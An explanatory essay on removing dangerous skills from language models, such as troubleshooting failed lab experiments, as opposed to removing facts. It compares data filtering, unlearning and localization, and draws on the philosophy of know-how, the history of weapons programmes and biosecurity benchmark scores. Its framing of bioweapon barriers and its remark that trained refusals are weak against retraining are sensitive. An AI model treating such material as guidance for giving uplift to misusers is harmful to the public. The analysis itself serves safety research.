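# Removing dangerous skills rather than facts from language models

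## What it means to remove a skill, and the case for trying

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually respond by training models to refuse such requests. Some researchers want to go further and remove the dangerous part of what the model has learned, so that a user who gets past the refusals still can't get that help. Most of this work has tried to remove facts. A rival argument is that the danger lies more in skills, such as working out why an experiment failed or turning a software flaw into a working attack, and that removal should target those instead.

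The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), an ordinary laboratory method, shows the difference. It makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling a mixture. In the annealing step of each cycle, short pieces of DNA called primers attach to the original and mark where copying starts. *Molecular Analysis of the Clavulanic Acid Regulatory Gene*, a study of a gene from a *Streptomyces* bacterium, gives the annealing temperature as 60°C. This is a fact that fits in a sentence, and anyone with the paper can check it. The paper also prints the whole programme, a procedure that runs from five minutes at 95°C, through 33 cycles with a temperature and a time for every step, to a final fifteen minutes at 72°C. The procedure is longer than the fact, but it is still text, and a careful beginner can follow it line by line.

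Suppose the beginner follows the procedure and the gel, the slab of jelly on which copied DNA shows up as bands, stays blank. The procedure doesn't explain what to do next. The skill is working through the possible causes and fixes until the right band appears. Sigma-Aldrich's *Troubleshooting PCR and RT-PCR Amplification*, a supplier's guide, lists several causes, including a faulty machine and too little or too much starting DNA, and suggests a control reaction with DNA and primers that have worked before. If the control gives a band, the machine and the reagents are probably fine, and the next things to check are the sample and the primers, which may have folded up or stuck to each other. *Exponential Megapriming PCR (EMP) Cloning* recommends trying a lower annealing temperature if the product is faint and a higher one if there are unwanted bands.

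Each of these rules is a fact, but somebody still has to decide which one fits the case and what to test first. *Polymerase Chain Reaction* (2012), a teaching article, calls each reaction "a unique experiment". Pal and Karim, in *Protocol for mitochondrial DNA isolation from Macrobrachium rosenbergii and Penaeus monodon*, advise readers with a failed PCR to verify the primers and ensure proper conditions. This is sound advice, but following it requires being able to tell what proper conditions would be. A skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task across new cases. Part of it may be tacit knowledge, which its holder has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. As a rough working test, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines a troubleshooting question as one whose answer only people who have tried the protocol themselves would know.

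### Four ways to take something out of a model

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, the model works through billions or trillions of examples in pre-training. With text, it predicts what comes next, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using a smaller number of chosen examples, or by rewarding good answers. In mathematics and coding, the reward can come from a computer's check of the result. Developers don't enter 60°C or the habit of running a control directly. Both emerge from the same long run of small adjustments, so neither has an entry that a developer could look up and delete.

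Data filtering acts before any of this, by leaving chosen material out of the training data so that the knowledge or ability does not form. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for biology text. A keyword search holds back documents with two or more terms from a blocklist and lets the rest through, which is most of them. A small language model then scores the documents held back, and the filter removes those above a threshold. They suspect that filtering suits knowledge in particular, because knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. That description fits 60°C well but troubleshooting poorly, since a model could learn troubleshooting from many harmless methods sections, textbooks and forum threads, and no blocklist would hold them all back.

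Unlearning changes a model after training. The developer assembles a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. The simplest method trains the model normally on the retain set and in reverse on the forget set, which makes it less likely to produce the forget set's texts. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals whenever it processes material like the forget set. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) states that, for safety purposes, the model should neither show nor retain anything that the forget set demonstrates, and should perform as it did before on unrelated tasks.

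Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word for something stricter. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set and *R* everything in *D* outside *F*. Let Θ<sub>R</sub> be a model trained from scratch on *R*, and Θ′ the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure. Unlearning succeeds, within a tolerance τ, if

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ<sub>R</sub>)) ≤ τ

where L is the distribution of models that the partly random process could produce and Dist is a chosen measure of the distance between two distributions. Put plainly, the result should look like a model that never saw *F*.

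An unlearned model can meet this definition and still have the dangerous skill, because the definition measures the influence of certain documents and the skill may not depend on them. Suppose *F* is every paper on dangerous viruses. A model retrained without those papers may still troubleshoot well because the rest of the library teaches troubleshooting, and an unlearned model that keeps the skill would then pass the test. Yoon and colleagues themselves discuss the related case of a model that learns from unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. It may later fail on those questions but keep the general ability that the solutions helped to build, which they call a derived capability.

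Most safety researchers use "unlearning" more loosely, for any change to a trained model that removes a chosen piece of knowledge or ability. Skills count as targets in this sense, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists "unsafe skills" among the things people may want to remove. The looser usage also makes the distinction between facts and skills less clear. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), for instance, groups factual and procedural information under "dangerous knowledge".

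Localization with deletion prepares for the removal during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted domain. Text labelled as belonging to that domain updates only the reserved part. For text labelled safe, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text without a clear label updates everything. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Compared with filtering, the method may tolerate some labelling errors, because what the network learns from unlabelled dangerous text can still concentrate in the reserved part. But it still needs some labels, and labelling a page as about virology is much easier than labelling it as teaching someone how to diagnose a failure.

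The remaining option is to avoid training the model on the task itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. If a model becomes good at exploitation (turning a software flaw into a working attack) partly because its developer rewarded it for thousands of successful exploits, the developer could leave those exercises out. Unlike data filtering, this withholds practice rather than reading material. It may not be enough, because the model could have learned much of the skill in pre-training or could carry it over from practice at ordinary programming.

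Any of these methods might remove a skill or only suppress it, meaning that the ability no longer shows but a little retraining can restore it. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about PCR may still have all its knowledge of PCR, which is why Yoon and colleagues class trained refusal as behaviour control. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It is also a matter of degree, because with enough data and computing power someone can teach almost any model almost anything. A sensible test is to compare how much data and computing power it takes to teach the skill to the treated model and to a comparable model that never had it. If the treated model needs far less, it had retained the skill.

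### The argument

The case for removing skills rests on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the other means available, such as web search.

1. Hazardous facts are largely public.
2. What stops most would-be misusers is a lack of competence.
3. Language models have part of that competence.
4. They can pass it to a user.
5. So a model stripped only of facts keeps most of its danger.

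Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, set out much of the reasoning early on. He argued that a language model, unlike a search engine, could combine scattered sources, point out variables the user did not know to ask about, and help when an experiment went wrong. He mostly proposed testing models before release and controlling access to models and to synthetic DNA, and the idea of removing skills came later.

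The empirical claim that hazardous facts are largely public is probably the least contested of the premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the kind of information models provide about weapons is already on the internet. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, says that a low-skilled person could readily find most of one part of its material through routine online sources. Some hazardous facts, such as those in classified or unpublished work, are not public, and the case for removing those still stands. Public facts can also be slow to find, so a model that produces in ten seconds what would take a novice a week of searching still helps that novice.

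The premise about competence is also empirical, and the evidence for it has to come from history and from people who have tried. Sandbrink's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose lead scientist, a virologist with a doctorate, had the protocols for one piece of work but could not make it succeed. Sandbrink grants that the cult's efforts also failed for other reasons. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* consider equipment and regulated materials important obstacles, along with the difficulty of carrying out complex procedures. The more that materials are the real obstacle, the weaker the premise is, and the less difference it makes to remove either facts or skills from a model.

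Tests are needed to find out whether models have part of the missing competence, but someone first has to say which part counts. Sandbrink expected models to help little with the manual skill of handling a pipette and more with the undocumented adjustments that an experienced worker could describe if asked. The premise requires only that models have the second kind of competence, but it must be the same competence that the novice lacks, and a troubleshooting exam might not show that.

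Having a skill is also different from being able to pass it on. A model can be excellent at diagnosing problems and still give poor advice to someone who cannot describe what went wrong, or who does not notice that anything did. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the advice, but on a computer, a model with the right tools can do much of the task itself without the user learning anything. A model's skill is therefore easier to use for attacks on software than for work with pathogens, and a finding in one field may not hold in the other.

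The conclusion, that removing only facts leaves most of the danger, is a piece of reasoning rather than an observation, and its logic is less obvious than it looks. Most harmful projects need facts and skill together. If so, why would removing either one not be enough? The answer has to be that a missing fact is cheap to replace. The user can look it up and paste it into the conversation, and the model can then put its skill to work on it. Uplift makes the same point as a subtraction:

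uplift = chance of success with the model and the web − chance of success with the web alone

When a model supplies a fact that anyone can find on the web, it adds nothing to what a person can do except the time it saves. The rest of what the model adds is whatever the web does not supply, which on the premises above is mainly skill. This reasoning fails if the skill is just as easy to replace, for example because another freely available model has it. The same problem applies to facts, and it limits what any single developer can achieve by removing either.

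So far the argument only says where the danger sits. Anyone who wants to act on it needs two more claims:

6. The skill can be removed selectively, without the legitimate abilities around it.
7. The removal can be verified.

Whether a skill can be removed selectively is partly a conceptual question. Troubleshooting a failed PCR means ruling out possible causes, and that reasoning is equally useful in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. Critics of the whole approach contend that "troubleshooting dangerous experiments" is only general reasoning plus some facts about dangerous experiments. If they are right, no method could remove the skill and leave the reasoning intact. If the skill is something narrower, experiments can test whether it can be removed. Barez and colleagues warn that even after a successful removal, a model may rebuild the ability by recombining harmless knowledge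 that was rightly kept.

Verifying that a skill is gone also requires defining what would count as evidence. Testers can check for a fact by asking for it in many different ways. A skill applies to an unlimited number of new cases, so when a model fails a test, the testers may only have chosen the wrong cases, or the model may have the ability without showing it. Question-based tests, the usual proxy, are of limited help. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score on their questions may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon requires. The argument for removing skills concerns the reverse case, in which a model scores badly on the questions but reasons very well once a user supplies the answers.

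A person can accept the four premises and the conclusion drawn from them but still reject either of these two claims. It might then be sensible to leave the skill in the model and restrict who may use it. Li and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for dual-use knowledge, in which the public gets the model after unlearning and approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, get the original.

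## Knowing how, knowing that and tacit knowledge

The case for removing skills depends on a skill being more than a collection of facts, which philosophers have debated for about eighty years. If knowing how to diagnose a failed experiment is just knowing many truths about experiments, then methods that remove facts could in principle remove the skill too, given a large enough forget set.

### Ryle's regress

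The modern debate began with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), whose argument he developed further in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle opposed what he called intellectualism, the view that acting intelligently always means considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. In one of his examples, a good chess player tells a bad one every rule, tactic and trick he knows. The bad player memorizes them all and can recite them on demand. He may still play badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him when he needs it or because he can't see how it applies to the position on the board.

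An intellectualist could say that the bad player lacks one more truth, about which maxim applies when. But he could memorise that as well, and misapply it. Ryle turned this into a regress argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives one version of it with three premises:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, meaning a statement that is true or false.
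2. Whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person has to contemplate that proposition.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. She uses her knowledge of how to make one (premise 2), which is knowledge of some proposition *p* (premise 1), so she has to contemplate *p* (premise 3). But contemplating *p* is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate *p*. That is knowledge of another proposition *q*, which she also has to contemplate, and so on without end, so she could never make the omelette. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the first.

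He also adapted a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises hold, the conclusion holds. The pupil agrees and recites this, but still doesn't see it. Adding more truths of the same kind doesn't help. This version is probably the closest to troubleshooting. A novice may know that the gel is blank and that the control reaction worked, and still not think to check the sample.

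Ryle held that know-how is a disposition, or tendency, to perform well across varied situations, and that people show it through what they do rather than what they can recite. He distinguished it from mere habit, which is acquired by drill, as when a circus seal learns its tricks. A recruit who learns to read maps also learns to notice and correct mistakes.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in their 2001 paper "Knowing How". They accept premise 2 only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, unlike a clumsy person who trips. People often contemplate a proposition without intending to, as when a driver brakes at a red light without setting out to think about the light, so the chain can stop after one step. The philosopher Carl Ginet had earlier attacked premise 3. Someone who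 automatically turns a doorknob to leave a room uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, but doesn't put that knowledge into words.

Ryle's defenders have restated his regress argument in a form that doesn't depend on contemplation. They argue that choosing which maxim to apply in a situation can be done well or badly, so it requires know-how even when it isn't deliberate. Intellectualists reply that a good choice may be evidence of know-how without having been guided by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further reply from Stanley, that if using knowledge always requires further know-how, Ryle's own account faces the same regress. The regress argument doesn't seem decisive, but the chess player example is still a problem for intellectualism.

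 The example asks how a person could know every relevant truth and still be unable to play.

Stanley and Williamson propose that someone knows how to swim if, for some way of swimming *w*, they know that *w* is a way for them to swim. They argue for this partly from grammar, since "she knows how to swim" has the same form as "she knows where to swim", and knowing where to swim is knowing a fact. The obvious objection is that a learner can know such a fact without being able to swim, for example after an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "that is a way you could swim too".

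Intellectualists usually answer that the learner knows the right proposition in the wrong manner. To know how to swim, one has to grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching from the poolside doesn't provide. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this can't solve the problem, and others suspect that the phrase is just another name for know-how. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason to take the whole proposal seriously. Carlotta Pavese gives perhaps the clearest account of the idea, which she models on computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given machine can execute. On her account, representing a task practically means representing it through instructions one can already carry out.

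### What the two views imply for removal

On the intellectualist view, know-how consists of propositions, so removing it is simple in principle. A developer would delete enough of the propositions, though it is hard to say which ones. The developer might stop a model from stating that a faint band calls for a lower annealing temperature without changing whatever the model uses to apply that rule to a user's results. On Pavese's account, the developer would need to delete something more like a routine than an encyclopedia entry. Many of the relevant truths are also very general, such as the advice to change one thing at a time, and developers would not want a model to lose them.

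On Ryle's view, a model could lose every maxim and keep the skill, just as his clever cook may never have considered any general truth about cooking. The skill may still be removable, because it is a disposition that depends on the model's structure, as a glass's fragility depends on the structure of the glass. The forget set should therefore contain performances, such as diagnoses and choices of what to test next, rather than statements, and a test of removal should require performances too.

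There is some evidence that people can have a skill without the related factual knowledge. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported in 1980 that patients with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words at about the normal rate and kept the skill for months, although they remembered little of the practice. Cohen and Squire used Ryle's terms, "knowing how" and "knowing that", to describe the result. But mirror reading is mostly a perceptual skill. Somebody who can't remember yesterday's control reaction would be poor at troubleshooting, so the finding doesn't show that troubleshooting skill survives the loss of facts.

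Ryle also held that knowing a fact takes know-how. Someone may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but be unable to use it to work out how far a village on the road between them is from Oxford. Ryle called this museum possession of knowledge, and he called being able to use the knowledge workshop possession. When a user pastes a fact into a conversation, the model immediately has workshop possession of it.

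Ryle also argued that people can partly know how to do something, whereas they either know a given fact or don't. Some philosophers dispute this contrast, but skills do seem to come in degrees. If so, removing a skill from a model would rarely be all or nothing, and a developer would have to decide how poor at troubleshooting the model must become.

Julia Tanney thinks much of this debate misreads Ryle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, she argues that "know-how" and "know-that" don't name two kinds of mental state. On her view, saying that her puppy knows how to sit on command and saying that he knows that he should sit on command are two ways of saying the same thing. If she is right, there may be no answer to which part of a model is the know-how. One can still ask what the model can do before and after a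 change to its weights, which is the more useful question for safety.

### Tacit knowledge and whether text can carry it

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he observed that we know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but can't say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright: for a given angle of unbalance, the curvature of the rider's path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a safety officer uses Polanyi's term for the knowledge he "picked up here and there" over nearly three decades in the job.

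Machines can learn some things that people can't put into words. Face-recognition software learns from examples, so no programmer has to write down what makes a face familiar. For a language model, it matters more whether the knowledge leaves enough traces in text, which depends on why the knowledge is tacit.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, studied laboratories in the early 1970s that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that did succeed had contact with people who had already built one. Some of what the papers left out was ordinary, such as the length of one electrical lead, which nobody had realised was important. Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

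Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't said, because they keep it secret, don't know that the listener needs it, or have never noticed it. The electrical lead is an example. A language model can learn this knowledge from text once someone writes it down, and it can be trained on far more forum threads, theses and supplementary files than any apprentice could read. It might also infer some of it from many partial accounts. Unrecorded knowledge is harder to acquire, though a model that reasons well may work it out or suggest an experiment that would reveal it.

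Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance a bicycle or handle a pipette smoothly. Collins thought it was less mysterious than Polanyi had suggested, because a rider could follow Polanyi's rule as an instruction if the bicycle fell slowly enough. Human bodies and brains are too slow to do this at normal speed. Text can describe the movement and list the signs that it is going wrong, but the reader still has to practise. A language model with no body can hold the description but not the ability. A laboratory robot might make the human ability unnecessary.

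Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. A cyclist in traffic needs to know how to balance, but also what drivers in that city expect, which varies by place and decade. Collins argued that people acquire such knowledge only by living in the community, and that no one knew how to build a machine that could do so. His main example was fluent use of natural language. Language models are a difficult case for his argument because they have acquired much of that fluency from the community's writing. They may still lack what members of a particular laboratory know, such as whose cell cultures to trust, since hardly anybody writes that down for outsiders.

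So a language model can most plausibly hold the unsaid kind of tacit knowledge, along with some of the communal kind. Troubleshooting draws heavily on both. It also draws on bodily knowledge when the cause of a problem is a clumsy movement that the novice hasn't noticed, and the model then depends on what the novice reports.

### The weapons programmes

The historical case that acquiring competence is the main obstacle comes largely from nuclear and biological weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the historical record and on designers' recollections. In The Independent, they wrote that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had expected producing the fissile material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los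 Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Later programmes fit this picture, though loosely. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took about four years after the war to test a bomb. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took more than five years from its January 1947 decision to build one. Both might have been quicker if design were only a matter of copying documents, but both also had to build reactors and find uranium, so the delays don't show how much a lack of skill slowed them. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* puts fissile material first in its list of what a nuclear programme needs, which also includes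 money, processing plants and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Designers' recollections have a different weakness, since people whose work depends on judgement have reason to think it indispensable.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons would be, in a qualified sense, uninvented if design work stopped and the designers had no successors. The documents would survive, but a later generation would have to reinvent part of the work. This is the nearest historical parallel to removing a skill from a language model and leaving the facts.

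The parallel fails in one important respect, because a model's skills are easy to copy even if no one has ever put them into words. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the two sociologists' definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store and copy by impersonal means, such as computer files. Tacit knowledge can't be copied this way, so it spreads slowly from person to person. But a model's weights are a computer file, so anyone who has the file can copy all the model's skills in minutes, and those skills aren't lost when human experts retire.

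For biological weapons, the fullest statement is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that such programmes have been slow and expensive and have rarely achieved what their sponsors wanted. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so the work depends on specialised knowledge. She considers lack of access to that knowledge the greatest barrier. She also emphasises management, because secrecy and rigid hierarchies stop people from learning from one another. Kathleen Vogel reached similar conclusions from the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Other Soviet institutes had already developed the plant's process, but experienced staff had to come with it and adapt it to the new site.

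These cases are good evidence that documents alone are not enough. They are weaker evidence about terrorists, because states wanted weapons that they could produce in quantity, store and deliver reliably, while someone who wants to cause one outbreak may need much less. Most of the cases also predate the internet. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has since eroded only part of the tacit-knowledge barrier.

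Aum Shinrikyo is a widely cited case, and it can be read in several ways. The cult's work with bacteria and toxins caused no known deaths, but its chemists produced a nerve agent, and the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. This contrast fits the view that working with living organisms requires more tacit knowledge than chemistry does. But accounts of the biological failures also mention unsuitable starting material, haste, and a leadership that chose people for loyalty. A good adviser might have helped with the starting material, but it is much less clear that one could have helped with how the leadership chose people.

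### The case against the barrier

The Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory in California ran in the 1960s, is evidence against the idea that only an apprentice can learn to design nuclear weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked whether they could produce a credible design from unclassified material. After about three years they had one that the laboratory's experts considered workable. However, the three were trained physicists, and they were not asked to build anything, whereas much of the effort at Los Alamos had gone into building.

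The most direct attack on the barrier in biology comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, and four co-authors draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They use a division close to Collins's, into weak, somatic and communal, but consider it the wrong guide to risk. Some bodily skills are quick to learn, and some expert judgement is hard to acquire but unnecessary for causing harm. They rank skills by how long a person needs to acquire them:

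| Skill | Time needed, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

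They accept that the skills at the bottom are real barriers, but object that people lump all five together and then treat the whole as insurmountable. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. About 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They also argue that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

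These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that people can learn it alone and in secret, because degree students have instructors and iGEM teams have advisers. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues instead that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and can't be learned by reading. Jia and colleagues can reply that unsupervised learning takes weeks instead of days, which is still a short time. The two sides are partly discussing different skills, and they would agree on more if they always specified which skill they meant.

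That approach can't settle how far down the table a would-be attacker has to go. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. If they are right, premise 2 of the argument for removal, that a lack of competence stops most would-be misusers, is doubtful. Removing expert troubleshooting from a model would then protect less than advocates hope, because the attacker wouldn't need it. But if the work usually runs into failures that no document covers, a model that can diagnose them replaces years of experience, and removing that ability could make a large difference. Biosecurity researchers have good reason not to publish the details that would decide the matter.

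Direct evidence is also hard to interpret. Novices with language models did poorly in a 2025 laboratory trial, and some observers attributed this to the tacit-knowledge barrier. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that wrong advice from the models had also held the novices back.

### Hard cases for the distinction

A written troubleshooting guide seems to turn a skill into facts. Ryle would say that it belongs to "manuals for novices", extracted from the practice of people who already know how. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, adds that following a manual is itself a skill, since the reader of assembly instructions must know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. But common failures may require little of this skill, because an ordinary careful reader can work through a guide that lists ten causes and a check for each. A language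 model without laboratory know-how that can still read would do the same with a guide that the user pasted in, and no developer would remove the ability to read. The skill worth targeting is therefore the ability to solve problems that the guides don't cover.

How good the result must be matters as much as the kind of knowledge involved. Ryle rightly remarked that a chef's excellence lies in the cooking and not in quoting Mrs Beeton, the author of a famous Victorian cookery book. But a beginner who can already boil water and tell when an egg has set will often produce something edible from a recipe. Whether a recipe or a protocol is enough therefore depends on the standard required and on what the person following it could already do.

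A model may be able to explain a technique it can't perform. Stanley and Williamson describe a ski instructor who teaches a stunt he can't do himself, and they say he knows how to do it. Philosophers who think know-how requires ability disagree, but for safety, his pupils' progress matters more than whether he counts as knowing how. Ryle noticed that good performers can be bad advisers, and bad performers good advisers, because advising takes abilities of its own: to abstract, to express and to impress.

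Collins tested something similar on himself. After years among physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered a set of questions about their field, though he couldn't do their work. Of nine physicists who compared his answers with those of a fellow physicist, seven couldn't tell which were which and two took Collins for the physicist. He calls this interactional expertise, and it is roughly what a language model can contribute in a laboratory. The test also shows that fluent answers are weak evidence that the speaker could get an experiment to work. In biology, then, the skill to remove would be advising a novice, which means asking the right questions, interpreting a poor description of what happened, and proposing the next test.

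## How well language models troubleshoot laboratory experiments

Several organisations have tried to measure this advisory skill in language models. Their benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) cover different parts of troubleshooting. An example from a teaching laboratory shows these parts.

A student wants harmless *E. coli* bacteria to take up a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. She mixes the two, warms the mixture briefly and spreads it on a plate containing the antibiotic, where only bacteria with the plasmid can grow. The next morning the plate looks empty. She first has to check it closely for tiny colonies, since a few colonies and a bare plate suggest different problems. Then she lists possible causes. The cells may be dead, the plasmid may be faulty, or she may have poured the plate with the wrong antibiotic. Finally, she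 ranks the causes by likelihood. If she built the plasmid herself and bought the cells from a reliable supplier, the plasmid is the more likely cause.

The last step is to choose a test that tells the causes apart. Repeating the experiment with twice as much plasmid is tempting, but another empty plate would fit every cause on her list. It would be better to give the same cells a plasmid that worked last week. Bayes' rule puts a number on the difference:

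odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | faulty plasmid) / P(result | dead cells)

Suppose she initially thinks a faulty plasmid is twice as likely as dead cells. Colonies should appear in the control about 95% of the time if her plasmid is the problem, and perhaps 5% of the time if the cells are dead, to allow for a mix-up. Seeing colonies would therefore multiply the odds by 19, from 2:1 to 38:1. If she doubled the plasmid instead, an empty plate would be about equally likely under either explanation, so it would hardly change the odds.

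In most benchmarks the question includes the observation, and in many it also lists possible answers, so the test-taker mainly has to rank them. Few benchmarks require the test-taker to choose the next experiment.

### The virology and pathogen tests

The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published in 2025 (Götting et al.). SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test was created because many older benchmarks only test whether a model can retrieve knowledge, while success in science often depends on hard-to-find tacit knowledge and on connecting separate pieces of information.

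VCT questions concern laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces an open-weight model called Beam, describes the current version, VCT-V2. It has 279 questions, of which 172 require an image. In the recommended format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick every correct one and no incorrect ones. If S<sub>i</sub> is the set of correct statements for question *i*, and Ŝ<sub>i</sub> is the set that the test-taker picks, the score over N questions is

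accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝ<sub>i</sub> = S<sub>i</sub>]

where the bracket counts as 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

This rule makes guessing nearly useless, but it also gives competent people low scores. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get a seven-statement question fully right only about 21% of the time (0.8<sup>7</sup>). *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that expert virologists averaged a similar 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their specialties.

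Models have improved considerably since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly three points lower, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. If each question has seven statements, a score of 61% corresponds to judging about 93% of statements correctly, so the model does outperform experts, but by less than the threefold difference in scores suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra did about equally well on VCT and on VCT-V2, which SecureBio revised to make shortcuts harder, and this is some evidence that shortcuts don't explain the high scores.

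The 61% figure comes from a version of the model with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, and SecureBio excluded any questions the model refused. It therefore measures what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from it, so it is the right measure for a developer considering removal.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on the HPCT, the text-only part of VCT-V2, and two broader SecureBio tests. One, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The other, World-Class Biology (WCB), requires written answers to research scenarios, and three language models grade the answers against a rubric that experts wrote.

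| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best open-weight model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-V2, text only | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52% |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | Beam, 61% | 61% |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% |
| WCB | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on HPCT, and the lowest scored 48.3%. The order of the top five means little, because they were within one point of each other on a test of 100 questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of almost nine points either way for the 48.1% that OpenAI's older open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored on HPCT.

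Meta mainly tested Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small model it built for programming. CWM scored 31.2% on HPCT and 23.8% on the text-only VCT, about level with the experts on both. So a model can do about as well as experts on these tests without being large or built for biology. A developer who wanted to release a programming model without laboratory skills would probably have to take steps to keep them out.

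The expert scores also need careful interpretation. The experts answered subsets of questions chosen to fit their fields, which should have helped them, while the models answered every question. But the test measures only what one person can do with a written question, whereas a working virologist with a failed experiment can look at the cells again and ask a colleague. The human score also varies with the version of the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* uses 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio and reports an average human score of 40%, nearly twice the usual figure, probably because the questions or the answer format differ. A model's score is therefore informative only when compared with a human score from the same version.

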